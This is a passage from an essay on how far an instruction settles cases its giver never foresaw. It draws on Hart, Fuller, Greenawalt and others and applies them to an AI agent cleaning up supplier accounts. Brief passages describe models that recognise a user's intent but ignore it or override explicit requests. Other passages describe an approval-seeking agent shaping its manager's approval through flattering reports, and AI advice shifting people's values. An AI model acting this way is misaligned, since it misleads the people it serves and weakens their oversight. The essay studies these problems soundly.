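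Rule-makers and judges can try to avoid these later choices by fixing the meaning of the words once and for all. In the Harvard lecture, Hart imagined a judge who defines a vehicle as anything that normally travels on land, can carry a person and propels itself. This would keep the electric toy car out of the park and let in bicycles and aeroplanes. The definition is clear, but nobody chose those results with the park in mind. Hart later wrote that such definitions settle questions "in advance, but also in the dark". The two more careful wordings the manager might have typed would also have settled the charity's case before anyone had considered it.

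### What follows for instructions

Hart was writing about law, but his reasoning applies to instructions with little change:

1. The words of an instruction decide a case only where people have a settled way of applying them.
2. The giver's purpose decides a case only if the giver's aims already settle how much that purpose matters compared with whatever else is at stake.
3. In some unforeseen cases, people have no settled way of applying the words, and something is at stake that the giver's aims do not rank against the purpose.
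4. In those cases, neither the words nor the giver's purpose contains the answer.
5. So an agent that acts in such a case is making a choice, and not discovering one that the giver had already made.

In case C, the manager wanted a tidier list of suppliers and presumably didn't want to cause trouble. The manager has no view, even a private one, about how much trouble for a charity would be acceptable for the sake of a tidier list.

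The third premise is easy to overuse. An aim is unsettled only when the giver's existing priorities fail to decide the matter, and they can decide a matter the giver never thought about. In case A, the manager had never consciously weighed a tidy list against the tax records, but both sides took it for granted that the company obeys tax law, and this matters far more than a tidy list.

Some lawyers would object that the rule's purpose already contained the answer and that the judge only draws it out. Hart thought nobody could refute this, because it amounts to a proposal to count a rule's aims as part of the rule. He rejected the proposal for two reasons. First, we can describe the same facts less mysteriously by saying that rules are incomplete and that people complete them by considering aims. Second, the proposal suggests that every case is as debatable as the one about roller skates,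 when the park rule clearly forbids cars.

### How Hart's idea differs from Waismann's

Hart credited Waismann with the idea of open texture, but Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, argues that Hart changed it substantially. Waismann was thinking of events so strange that nobody can now imagine them. Hart's legislators, who banned vehicles from a park, happened to be thinking about cars and could easily have thought of roller skates. If a drafter spent many hours listing everything in a park that might count as a vehicle and wrote a clause for each, the remaining surprises would begin to resemble Waismann's.

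Bix also thinks that Hart was mainly explaining why people should apply rules in a way that leaves room for judgement, rather than offering a theory of meaning. Hart often writes as if words force judges to choose, but he admits that judges could adopt rigid definitions, and he objects to this because the results would be bad.

Bix uses an example to show why the scope of a word matters more in rules than in conversation. If a friend in the park points at a skateboard and calls it "that vehicle", you may find this quaint, but you know what she is talking about. But someone who must obey a rule against vehicles needs to know whether it covers skateboards.

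Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, agrees that Hart and Waismann were describing different things and partly blames the translation for the confusion. Waismann's German phrase referred to the porosity *of concepts*. The English term "open texture" leaves out "of concepts", which made it easier for lawyers to apply it to law as well as language. Legal scholars still disagree about whether Hart meant the open texture of law or of language, and Thornton finds that some switch between the two without noticing.

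Hart's version is more useful for instructions because agents constantly meet things that the giver could have thought of but didn't. But if Bix is right, a giver could reject Hart's recommendation and tell the agent to apply a rigid test whatever happens. The agent would then have an answer in case C, and the giver would have accepted in advance that it might be a bad one.

### Fuller's objection

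Lon Fuller, who taught at Harvard Law School, replied to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He objected to Hart's account of the core of clear cases, though he largely accepted that other cases are doubtful. He took Hart to be saying that a judge can apply a word such as "vehicle" to its standard instances without asking what the rule is for, and he thought nobody ever interprets a rule this way.

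Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens think it would be an eyesore and appeal to the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked Hart whether the truck belongs in the core or the penumbra. The truck is as standard a vehicle as a car, but it seems odd to think that a rule meant to keep traffic out has settled whether the town may have this memorial.

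Fuller's next example is a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police bring two men before a judge. One is a passenger who was waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had settled on a bench for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law. He clearly thought not, although only the passenger had slept.

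He also quotes part of an imaginary statute: "All improvements must be promptly reported to …" If the missing words are "the head nurse", the improvements are presumably in patients' health, but if they are "the Town Planning Authority", the improvements are to land or buildings. Without the rest of the sentence, we can't apply "improvement" even to a standard instance. The words also affect each other, since an improvement has to be something a person can report, and what counts as a report depends on why anyone wants the information.

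According to Fuller, the car is an easy case even if purpose is always involved, because every plausible purpose gives the same answer. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule is there to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking in it, so we don't stop to ask about the rule's purpose.

Fuller knew that judges could abuse this approach. A judge might reason that a law against selling absinthe exists to promote health, that absinthe is a wholesome drink, and that the law therefore requires everyone to sell it. To prevent this, Fuller relied on what he called the structure of a law, meaning its internal coherence and its relation to other rules. Judges may be creative within that structure but may not go beyond it. He admitted that the structure has a penumbra of its own.

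### How much of Hart's argument survives

Schauer thinks Fuller had a valid point but that the truck was a poor example. A truck on a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle, especially if someone has taken out the battery, so the words of the rule would not forbid it. The snoring passenger is a better example because he was asleep by any physiological test.

Schauer also argues that the truck example undermines Fuller's theory of meaning. If the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule about vehicles. The truck causes difficulty only because people already know that trucks are vehicles, whatever the purpose of this rule. Words must have some meaning apart from the immediate context, or we could never understand a sentence we had not heard before.

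On Schauer's view, the language in Fuller's examples is clear, but following it would produce a silly result. Schauer suggests this might be a *legal* kind of open texture, in which the law is uncertain even though its language isn't. Courts have handled such cases differently. In 1868, the US Supreme Court held that an officer who arrested a mail carrier had not broken a law against obstructing the mail. In 1985, it enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" literally, despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. Schauer thinks a legal system can reasonably accept some bad results to keep officials from rewriting its rules.

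In 1983, as Schauer reports, Hart conceded that a legal system could distinguish the core of a rule from its penumbra by looking at purpose or intention instead of the words. He could therefore agree with Fuller about the truck and the passenger, and deny only that every legal system *must* treat them this way.

This concession does not affect the toy car, and Fuller's own explanation of easy cases helps show why. A noisy car is an easy case because quiet and safety both require keeping it out. An electric toy car is nearly silent, so a council that wanted quiet could let it in. But a child might drive it into somebody, so a council that wanted safety might keep it out. If the council wanted both and never considered a case in which they conflict, asking what the rule is for will not settle whether the toy car is allowed.

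A purpose can also fail to settle a case when no other purpose conflicts with it. Suppose the last train from Fuller's station is cancelled, and a passenger lies down on a bench for the night. The purpose of the law is to stop people from taking up benches that weary passengers need. She is a weary passenger, but she is taking up a bench where three others could sit, so the purpose gives the judge reasons both to let her stay and to move her.

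Fuller might have accepted this. He wrote that interpreters try to discern the thought behind a law but also inevitably help to create it. Hart would have emphasized the creating more, but the two men differ little on cases of this kind. Fuller's objection gives an agent good reason to consider an instruction's purpose even when the words seem clear, as the agent must in case A to save the invoices, but it does not show that the purpose will always provide an answer.

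### Experiments on text and purpose

Hart and Fuller also seem to have disagreed about how people apply rules in practice. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) tested this in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, using four experiments with volunteers recruited mainly through social media.

In one experiment, 200 people, about half of them with legal training, read stories about four rules, including "no vehicles in the park" and "no sleeping at the station". The stories varied independently in whether a character broke the text of the rule and whether they defeated its purpose. For example, if a homeowner bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a guest in brand-new shoes breaks only the text, while a guest with muddy bare feet defeats only the purpose. The estimated probability that a participant would judge the rule violated was 62 per cent when the character broke only the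 text and 22 per cent when they defeated only the purpose.

In another experiment, 272 people considered a restaurant that had banned dogs after one annoyed the customers. Nearly everyone (97 per cent) said a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 7 per cent said a goldfish did. They were almost evenly divided about a guide dog, which 48 per cent called a violation.

These results seem to favour Hart, but they partly depend on how the experimenters asked the question. In a further experiment, 364 people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that somebody had broken a rule. Some also had to say whether the person was morally blameworthy.

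| | Broke only the text | Defeated only the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Also answered a question about blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |
| Did not answer a question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |

People distinguished the two kinds of case only if a separate question let them express moral disapproval. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who judge spontaneously let their moral views affect whether they think someone broke the rule, and that the extra question makes them separate the two judgments.

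The remaining experiment used 24 borderline cases. In one, a law forbids drivers to send text messages, and a driver dictates a message to his phone and crashes. Separate groups, 175 people in all, judged whether the driver broke the law, whether he sent a text message while driving, and whether he was blameworthy. Across the 24 cases, judgements that someone had broken the rule correlated about equally with judgements about the rule's wording (0.55) and about blame (0.61). Hart could easily accept this, since he had always said that people must look beyond the words in borderline cases.

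Later work found a similar preference for the text in other countries. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues ran a survey experiment at 15 sites and found that people generally relied more on the letter of a rule than on its spirit, though how strongly they did so varied a good deal between sites. Legal experts were more inclined than other people to disregard their moral opinion of what someone had done, and Universiteit Leiden (2022), where one of the researchers worked, reports that lawyers favoured the text even when it conflicted with that opinion.

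The experiments matter for communicated intent, which depends on what a giver can expect an agent to recognise, though they don't show how anyone *ought* to interpret a rule. A giver who says "no dogs" and assumes that everyone will exempt guide dogs would be wrong about roughly half of the people in the restaurant study. The experimenters also told participants what the rules were for, so they were mostly testing conflicts between a rule's words and a known purpose, not cases like the toy car, where the purpose itself is unsettled.

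### Private instructions

Hart was writing about rules that a legislature gives to a whole population, whose members have to apply most of them without asking anyone. Clear wording helps strangers who disagree about values to know what they may do and to predict what others will do. Schauer gives the example of a driver who arrives at the park with a family and a picnic, sees the sign and turns around. The manager instructed a single agent, and few other people need to predict how the agent will interpret the instruction. The manager therefore has less to lose if the agent departs from the literal words to serve an obvious purpose, so Fuller's approach suits a private instruction better than many laws.

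The manager is also easier to reach than a legislature. Hart says every legal system compromises between rules people can safely apply themselves and questions it leaves open for officials to decide once a case arises. Judges make many of these decisions, often about laws whose authors died long ago. The manager is only in a meeting and may need less than a minute to decide about the charity.

If the agent doesn't ask the manager, there is no court to decide instead. The agent lacks the authority of a judge, who can rule on the toy car and whose ruling may guide later courts as a precedent. Bix points out that Hart writes throughout about how "we" make a rule and then make "our" aim more determinate, as if the same people always made the rule and applied it. This is unusual in law, but it would describe a manager who considered the charity and made a decision. If the agent closes the account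 on its own judgement, the manager's aim remains unsettled, and the manager may come out of the meeting and decide that the account should have stayed open.

But private instructions may leave fewer cases open than laws do. Hart accepted that a speaker who hears about a new case can sometimes say "that's what I meant all along", even if they had never thought of that case. He considered this rare in law, where several alternatives are often almost equally attractive, but thought it may well describe how we interpret our own wishes and other people's. Elsewhere in the lecture he says that legal rules, unlike commands, apply to more than the cases their makers had in mind. But commands seem to do this too, since the manager's instruction protected the invoices in case A even though the manager had never thought about them.

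## How far communicated intent reaches beyond what the giver thought of

People can mean to rule something out without having thought of it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines that someone asks him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The person then says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether "the exclusion of the game with dice" must have come before the speaker's mind. It need not have. Adults who ask for a children's game seldom have a list of forbidden ones in mind, but the complaint is still true.

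In the 1830s, the jurist Francis Lieber gave the example of a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and says, "fetch some soupmeat." His *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* lists eight things the servant understands without being told, including that the money is for the meat and not a present, that he should buy the sort of meat the household normally uses, that he should bring back the change, and that the meat is for the family and not for himself. The housekeeper probably has few of these in mind, but if the servant eats the meat on the way home, she can still say that she didn't mean him to.

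John Searle imagines ordering a hamburger in a restaurant. The waiter brings one sealed in a block of plastic so hard that it takes a jackhammer to open. No customer thinks to add "and not in plastic", but the waiter has not brought what Searle ordered.

In each example, the instruction settles a case the giver never thought of, so an unforeseen case isn't always open. But people also say "I didn't mean that" when it isn't true, so we need to know what makes it true.

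### How a giver can exclude what they never considered

One explanation is that instructions are general. A manager who says "Close the supplier accounts we no longer use" intends the agent to close the account of a stationery firm that went bankrupt years ago, even if the manager has forgotten the firm existed. Wittgenstein makes the same point about a teacher who explains how to continue a number series. The teacher intends the pupil to write a particular number at the hundredth place, but may never have thought about that place.

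This works well for what an instruction includes but badly for what it excludes, because gambling with dice is still a game and a hamburger in plastic is still a hamburger. We could say that the adult meant "a game suitable for children", but we would still have to explain how the adult could mean that without saying or thinking those words.

One possible reply is that the instruction does cover dice, and the agent merely has a good reason to depart from it. Kent Greenawalt, a law professor at Columbia, considers a similar reply in *From the Bottom Up* (1997), a study of simple instructions between people. In his example, a parent tells a child to go to her room and stay there for fifteen minutes, and a bear comes in through the window. Greenawalt finds it awkward to say that the instruction means the child should stay, when anybody would want and expect her to leave. A literalist could make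 an exception for obvious cases like the bear, but then there is no clear point at which the literal meaning fits badly enough to be given up.

A giver's readiness to say no to something is good evidence that they meant to exclude it, but it is not enough to make that what they meant. The adult would have said no to dice if anyone had asked, and this seems close to explaining why they meant to exclude dice. But people would say no to many things that they have not communicated. The manager would have said no to closing the old friend's account, and the agent could not have learned this from the instruction. People can also answer questions they had never settled before, as the manager could about the charity after a minute's thought.

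A better explanation is that the two sides take the same things for granted. In *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, Eskridge (1995) says the errand seems straightforward because the housekeeper and the servant share assumptions that turn out to be true. The manager and the agent likewise assume that the company keeps the records the law requires.

People can share an endless number of assumptions that they have never thought about. Lieber noticed that if the housekeeper had spelled out all eight of her unstated conditions, each would have needed further conditions. He recalls nursery stories about a pedant who starves because he tries to speak so exactly that he never manages to ask for food. Lieber's editor, William Hammond, adds a real example from 1838, when a boiler exploded on a Thames steamboat and killed a fireman. The coroner's jury described the accident in one very long sentence, which specified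 that the boiler contained water and that the fire heating it was part of the engine. A court still found the document defective because it did not state when the boiler exploded or when the man died.

Searle concluded that this background consists largely of abilities and habits rather than beliefs. We don't need to settle that here, because one general assumption can cover any number of cases. If the waiter and the customer both assume that the customer wants to eat the food, they don't need separate views about plastic, concrete and glue.

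Shared assumptions are less helpful when they turn out to be false. Greenawalt analyses Eskridge's extension of Lieber's story, in which Georgia goes away and tells her servant, Kent, to buy soupmeat every Monday at Store X, which then burns down. Both had assumed that the store would be there, but Kent can't work out from that assumption where to go instead.

Kent can rely on the purpose of the errand, which he and Georgia both know. If Store Y is similar and close by, buying the meat there is the most faithful thing he can do. Purpose also explains the dice example, since the adult wanted the children to have harmless fun and could expect anyone to realise this.

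But an agent that follows an instruction's purpose can go beyond anything the giver meant. Suppose Georgia and Kent have always understood "soupmeat" as beef. Georgia later writes that she is worried about cholesterol, and Kent learns that beef is high in it and buys chicken. Greenawalt thinks Kent may well be doing the right thing, but hesitates to say that he is carrying out the original instruction, since the shops still sell beef and beef is what Georgia meant. Greenawalt has some doubt even about Store Y, because it seems artificial to say that Georgia implicitly told Kent to go there if neither of them had another shop in mind and their past dealings hadn't made it the second choice.

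None of these explanations is enough alone, but together they give a reasonable account. A giver means to exclude a case they never thought of if the words, shared assumptions and known purpose already rule it out and the giver could expect the agent to see this.

### A test for meaning and deciding

An example from Greenawalt helps show the limits of communicated intent. A basketball team is three points ahead with twenty-four seconds left, and the coach says, "Don't shoot; run out the clock." One player, Cheryl, then finds herself unguarded under the basket, with a shot she almost never misses.

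Suppose a player had asked the coach beforehand whether to pass up even the easiest shot. The coach might have said yes, or she might have said to take it if they were sure of scoring. She might also have said, "I wasn't thinking of those," and then given a ruling. With either of the first two answers, she could be telling the players what she already meant, but with the third she is making up her mind.

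People often leave out "I wasn't thinking of those", so we need another way to tell the difference. We can imagine that the agent describes the case to the giver immediately after receiving the instruction. The giver's answer reports what they meant if:

1. the giver can answer without weighing anything that they had not already settled;
2. the answer follows from words, assumptions or purposes that both sides already shared; and
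3. a third party who knew the instruction and its background could have given the same answer.

When a giver is asked about a case they never considered, they are making a decision if they have to weigh something new. If they answer at once, but for a reason only they know, they are revealing a private preference.

| Account | What the manager would probably say | What the answer rests on | Result |
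|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: the invoices | "Not if it destroys the invoices." | Both sides assume that the company obeys tax law | The manager meant this |
| Case B: the renamed supplier | "But we do still use them." | The ordinary meaning of "use", and the delivery records | The manager meant this |
| Case C: the charity | "Do they? How much do they order, and who pays?" | Nothing that the two sides share | The manager has to decide |
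| The friend's firm | "Leave that one." | A friendship that the manager kept quiet about | A private preference |

Case C is open only because of its details. If the staff handbook banned outsiders from ordering through company accounts, or if the company had publicly promised to support this charity, both the manager and an auditor could answer at once. An agent should therefore look for such facts before it concludes that a case is open.

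The same is true of Cheryl's shot. Greenawalt points out that a coach of beginners probably means them not to shoot at all, while a professional coach can trust her players to recognise an easy shot. The score also matters, because a team five points ahead gains a lot from another two. If it is only one point ahead, the opponents may be willing to give up two points to get the ball back and try for three.

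The giver may have settled some questions even in an open case. The manager would have to think about whether to close the charity's account, but not about whether the agent may close it by telling the supplier that the company has gone bankrupt.

The test doesn't draw a sharp line, because a giver may need to think for only a second or two. Greenawalt would be reluctant to call a question open if the instruction seems, on balance, to point one way. This seems right when the balance comes from things the giver and the agent share. In case C, the agent can find considerations on both sides, but nothing shared with the manager shows how much weight the manager would give to each.

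### Givers who rewrite their intent

The test is what the giver would have said at the time, but what givers say afterwards is not reliable evidence of that. If Cheryl shoots and misses, a coach who had never considered easy shots may well shout, "I told you not to shoot!", though she might have congratulated Cheryl if the ball had gone in. Greenawalt notes that a coach who later explains what she meant may be lying, may have forgotten, or may be unknowingly distorting what she meant.

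Wittgenstein describes a more innocent version of the problem. You are in pain while someone nearby is tuning a piano, and you say, "It'll soon stop." When asked whether you meant the pain or the piano, you say the piano. Wittgenstein wonders whether your answer reports a connection between your words and the piano or creates one, and is inclined to say it does both. It is partly a report because it implies that you would have given the same answer if asked when you first spoke. If the manager says in the evening, "I meant you to leave the charity alone," this isn't even partly a report, because in the morning the manager had no answer to give.

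A complaint from the manager afterwards is not good evidence of what the manager meant in the morning if the opposite outcome would have led to an equally natural complaint. If the agent closes the account and the charity complains to a newspaper, the manager may say, "Obviously I didn't mean that one." If the agent leaves the account open and the charity runs up a large bill in the company's name, the manager may say, "I told you to close everything we don't use." The invoices in case A are different, because it is hard to think of any outcome that would make the manager say, "I told you to destroy the tax records."

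The timing of the giver's explanation also matters. Greenawalt counts an explanation as part of the instruction if the giver offers it before the agent acts, and adds that even an inaccurate one may alter the original instruction. So if the manager comes out of a meeting at noon and says, "I only meant accounts that nobody orders through," the agent should leave the charity's account open, whether or not the manager correctly remembers what they meant that morning. If the agent has already closed the account, the remark can't change the information the agent acted on. An auditor can treat it as evidence, but should check it against the records.

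An agent that expects the instruction-giver to reinterpret an instruction afterwards may have a reason to be cautious, as another of Greenawalt's examples shows. Georgia writes that Kent should shop on Monday. They usually shop on Tuesdays and she often mixes up her days, so Kent thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that she meant Tuesday. Greenawalt thinks Kent might reasonably go on Monday anyway. If Georgia meant Tuesday, she will probably admit that the mistake was hers, but if she meant Monday and he waits, she may resent his second-guessing her. So even an agent trying to be faithful may find that the safest choice differs from what it thinks the giver probably meant.

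### Speakers who have nothing exact in mind

Several philosophers of language deny that speakers generally have a definite content in mind for the hearer to recover, although communicated intent may seem to require one. *Underspecification and Communication* (Buchanan, 2024) gives the example of Chet, a student getting ready for a party, who tells his friend Tim, "Every beer is in the bucket."

Chet is obviously not talking about every beer in the world. He could mean every beer they bought at the shop, every beer they will serve at the party, or every beer in the apartment, and these could be different beers. He probably has none of these exactly in mind, and even if he did, he couldn't expect Tim to pick it out from the others. Tim still understands him perfectly well. Jeffrey King calls this *felicitous underspecification*: the speaker's words and intentions leave the content unsettled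 without causing any problem. Buchanan thinks Chet puts forward a "cloud" of contents and doesn't assert any single one.

This is a problem for any theory on which understanding a speaker means recovering one exact content. It seems less of a problem for communicated intent, because an instruction can settle a case without having one exact content. Going a little beyond Buchanan, we can say that an instruction settles a case when every reasonable candidate in the cloud gives the same result. The manager's instruction might mean, among other things, "close the accounts that nobody orders through" or "close the accounts that none of our staff orders through". On every candidate, the agent should close the bankrupt stationery firm's account. The candidates give different results for the charity, so this view also leaves case C open.

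Buchanan notes that speakers tend to agree with suggested readings of their words, which makes the test harder to apply. If you say that Richard is tall and someone asks whether you mean tall for an executive, you may well say "Sure", and you may say the same if they ask whether you mean tall for someone from head office. Similarly, a busy manager might agree to whichever reading of "accounts we no longer use" the agent suggested. A yes to a leading question is therefore weak evidence of what the giver already meant.

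*Meaning without Gricean Intentions*, by Pavese and Radulescu, gives a stranger example. In a divided society, priests and citizens speak different languages, and neither group may learn the other's. A citizen who has secretly learned the priests' language robs a monastery and gets lost in the dark. He meets somebody but can't tell whether it is a priest or a citizen. He knows a string of sounds that asks for directions to the library in the priests' language and to the chapel in his own. Both buildings are near his escape route, so either answer will do. He makes the sounds, and the other person, who is a priest, gives him directions to the library.

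Pavese and Radulescu argue that the cunning citizen asked where the library was, although he had no particular intention to ask that. He also did not want the stranger to recognise his real intention. Grice's theory seems to give the wrong result here, because it requires a speaker to intend a particular response and to want the hearer to recognise that intention.

They support their view by comparing the citizen to a video-game player in an example from Michael Bratman. The player wins by hitting exactly one of two targets and loses by hitting both. Each target is hard to hit, so she fires at both. If she hits the left one, she hits it intentionally, although she never intended to hit that one in particular.

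One way to save the theory is to allow conditional intentions. The citizen intends to ask about the library if his hearer is a priest, and about the chapel if not. Pavese and Radulescu think such complicated intentions are the most promising way forward for followers of Grice. But they point out a drawback, since the priest will credit the citizen with a simple intention he doesn't have.

The example is a convincing objection to a strict version of Grice. To accommodate it, communicated intent has to be widened a little to cover whatever the speaker was prepared for the hearer to understand by the words. But the citizen had prepared for both kinds of hearer, and anyone who knew the priests' language could have said which question he had asked the priest. The manager had not prepared for the charity, even conditionally, so this broader account of meaning doesn't settle case C.

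### The sceptic about rules

A more radical objection is that nothing a giver has thought or done settles *any* new case. Saul Kripke developed this argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drawing on Wittgenstein's remarks. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past you used "plus" to mean a different operation, *quus*, which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should now answer 5.

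This is absurd, but explaining why it is wrong is surprisingly hard. All the sums you have done fit quus as well as addition. Even if you learned a general rule, the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way. Your disposition to say 125 doesn't obviously help, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition to carry the wrong digit doesn't show that a person meant something other than addition.

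If the sceptic is right, the manager meant the agent neither to keep the invoices nor to close the bankrupt stationery firm's account, since past uses of "close" also fit some strange rule on which the agent should now double the firm's orders. The argument applies equally to every case, so it cannot show that case A in particular is open. Competent people would still all close the stationery firm's account without discussion, but they would disagree about the charity's. Kripke's own response to the sceptic relies on this kind of agreement, because he thinks we credit someone with meaning addition when their answers fit those of the community.

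Wittgenstein similarly suggests that we judge whether a teacher meant the pupil to write a certain number by facts other people can check, such as whether the teacher has mastered the technique and taught it in the usual way. He also denies that we doubt something whenever we can imagine doubting it. A man might always check for an abyss behind his front door before stepping through it, and he might one day be right, but this gives the rest of us no reason to hesitate at our own doors. An explanation is good enough if it prevents the misunderstandings that would otherwise have happened.

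None of this refutes scepticism about what makes it true that somebody meant one thing and not another. But an agent can tell settled cases from open ones without answering that question, just as people can add without answering it.

### Agents that share less background

The sceptic's strange rules are harmless between people partly because people who grow up together tend to extend a rule to new cases in the same way. A giver may not be able to rely on this with a different kind of agent. For example, a servant from a country where people make soup from fish may learn much less from "fetch some soupmeat" than the housekeeper thinks.

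What a giver communicates depends on what they could expect the agent to recognise. If the housekeeper knows where the servant is from, she can't expect him to buy beef, and she hasn't told him to. If he has claimed to know the local cooking, she can expect him to buy beef, and he has misunderstood her if he buys fish. Greenawalt similarly says that the meaning of the coach's instruction should depend on what a player could know, not on something only the coach's husband knows.

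Current AI agents lack knowledge of local customs much more than general knowledge. A language model probably knows more tax law than the manager, so the manager can expect it to protect the invoices. But the model can't know that people at this company always telephone a supplier before closing its account unless someone has written that down. The manager's communicated intent may therefore reach many matters of general knowledge but not customs that any colleague would know.

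Agents working together need to share the background with one another as well as with the instruction-giver. In another of Greenawalt's examples, a coach under pressure shouts the wrong play number, and only Cheryl has played for her long enough to realise it. The other players will follow the number they heard, so Cheryl should too, even though she knows which play the coach wanted.

An agent may also recognise what someone means and fail to act on it. In July 2026, Kwon reported evidence of this in the study of messages whose senders wanted either recognition or criticism. The messages presented 60 objects, with eight wordings of each intention. To check that the probe reading the models' activations was not just learning particular phrases, Kwon trained it on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth. The probe still made no mistakes, while a classifier based only on which words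 appeared did no better than chance, at 48 per cent. The probe was also 99 per cent accurate on two of the models before they had any training as assistants, so these models had apparently learned to represent the intention from ordinary text.

The models' replies were less consistent. Three of the six often offered feedback the sender had not asked for, while the other three respected a wish for recognition 82 to 93 per cent of the time. Kwon then tried several ways of improving Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. One was *steering*, which adds a pattern associated with the intention to the model's internal activations while it writes.

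| What Kwon did | Share of replies that respected a wish for recognition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Told the model to consider what the person was looking for | 45% |
| Told the model explicitly what the person wanted | 93% |
| Steered the model's activations | 98% |

The vague hint made things worse, perhaps because the model treated it as encouragement to help. Steering also worked only at certain layers. By the 24th layer the probe could detect the intention perfectly, but steering there had almost no effect, while steering at the 28th made every reply follow the wish. Kwon concludes that the model represents the intention before it uses it, though he notes that other features of a model might show the same pattern.

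Steering sometimes overrode what people had explicitly asked for. Without it, Qwen2.5-3B and a larger model from the same family gave criticism to 77 and 80 per cent, respectively, of the people who wanted it. With steering, those figures fell to 7 and 12 per cent.

The models in this study were small and already old by 2026, and the larger ones mostly behaved better, so the failure rates are probably a poor guide to how often the strongest current agents fail. The gap between recognising an intention and acting on it matters more here. If an agent destroys the invoices in case A, it may have recognised the limit and ignored it, so we can't conclude that it lacked the background to understand the manager or that the manager failed to communicate.

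Recognition was weaker in another of Kwon's experiments, in which the messages only hinted at whether someone wanted sympathy for a problem or help solving it. The probe was right 71 to 86 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for the classifier given only the words. None of the experiments tested whether a model can recognise what a sender has excluded without thinking of it, as in the dice example.

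## Filling the gap with what the giver would have wanted

The manager never told the agent what to do about the charity's account, and their shared background doesn't settle the question. A natural suggestion is that the agent should work out what the manager would have wanted and do that. On this view, what the instruction-giver would have wanted decides every case the instructions leave open.

Imagining the giver's answer can also help an agent find out what the giver already meant, as with the invoices in case A. On the view discussed here, the imagined answer determines what the agent should do even when the giver would still have had to make up their mind.

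### Instructions as evidence

The best argument for the view starts from why people give instructions. The manager wanted the list of suppliers to end up in a certain state, and typing eight words was an easy way to get it there. If so, the instruction was only evidence of what the manager wanted, and the manager may still have wanted something in a case the instruction doesn't cover. When a doctor's thermometer breaks, the patient still either has a fever or doesn't, and the doctor can feel the patient's forehead. Likewise, when the words don't settle what to do, an agent can look at the manager's emails and at what the manager did in similar cases.

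If the argument is right, the agent can also treat every case the same way. It would ask what the manager wanted done about the invoices, the renamed supplier and the charity, and would never have to draw the blurry line between settled cases and open ones.

The weak point is the word "only". A cheque for £50 is good evidence that the customer wanted to pay £50, but the bank wouldn't pay out £60 if it learned that the customer had been willing to give more, because the cheque authorises a particular sum. An instruction similarly authorises some actions and makes the giver answerable for them, which is why the agent was right to close the old friend's account. But this reply works only where the instruction settles the case. The instruction doesn't settle the charity's case, so asking what the giver would have wanted could still be the right way to fill the gap.

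### Four versions of the giver

"What the manager would have wanted" could mean several things, because the imagined manager could know more or less than the real one and have more or less time to think. Suppose the charity is a food bank that pays its own bills, and the manager was in a hurry and dislikes outsiders using the company's name.

| Version | The question | A likely answer in case C |
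|---|---|---|
| The giver as they were | What would the manager have said that morning, given one sentence about the charity and ten seconds to reply? | Close it |
| The giver told the facts | What would the manager have said on learning that the food bank always pays and has no other supplier? | Keep it open |
| The giver after reflection | What would the manager have said after an hour's thought, including about who is liable if the food bank stops paying? | Give the food bank two months to open its own account, then close this one |
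| The giver's later approval | What will the manager say that evening about whatever the agent did? | Either course is fine, if nothing has gone wrong |

If the agent asks what the manager would have wanted at the time, it is consulting the person who actually gave the instruction, but it also inherits that person's hurry and ignorance. Imagining that the manager knew the facts removes the ignorance, but someone has to choose which facts to include. The manager might answer differently again on hearing that the food bank's treasurer has been rude about the company. If the agent also imagines the manager reflecting for long enough, the manager might even conclude that the whole clean-up was a mistake, and an agent guided by that conclusion would stop doing what it was told.

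Later approval has a practical advantage, since the agent can observe it. But the agent also influences it, and an agent that aims at approval has a reason to do so. An agent that reports "I closed an account that an unauthorised third party was using" will probably please the manager, and so will one that reports "I kept the food bank supplied." Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems built to satisfy human intentions will tend to change those intentions. They simulated people taking advice from truthful, non-coercive AI systems. When the systems could affect people's values at all, those values could shift drastically, even if the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations were simple, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

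Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, ranks AI systems by how much they model the user. Its example is a user who asks for a cure for cancer.

1. An AI with no understanding of human intentions might propose removing the cancer in a way that kills the patient, and the user has to veto the plan.
2. An AI with a general idea of what people care about would avoid such plans without being told.
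3. An AI that also models what the user expects can point out where it expects something different.
4. An AI with a psychological model of the user can predict what the user wants, and guess why.
5. An AI that extrapolates from this model can notice that some further fact might change the user's mind.
6. At the top, the AI does what the user would have asked for if the user were as intelligent as the AI. The name for this is *extrapolated volition*.

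The second level is enough to save the invoices in case A, and the third is enough to catch the manager's mistake about the renamed supplier in case B. The charity in case C needs at least the fifth. At that level, unless people trust the model a great deal, Arbital recommends warning the user about the fact rather than acting on what the user would supposedly have said. One reason is that users may stop checking a system that guesses right 99 per cent of the time, and so miss the occasional serious error. So even on an account that favours predicting what the user would want, the system should mostly use its prediction in case C to inform the manager.

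### Judges who imagine the legislature

Lawyers have argued about hypothetical preference for much longer. Aristotle thought that when a general law fails to fit a case, the judge should supply what the lawgiver would have said if present. Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, revived the idea in 1983 under the name *imaginative reconstruction*. The judge tries to think like the legislators who passed the law and imagine how they would have wanted it to apply to the case.

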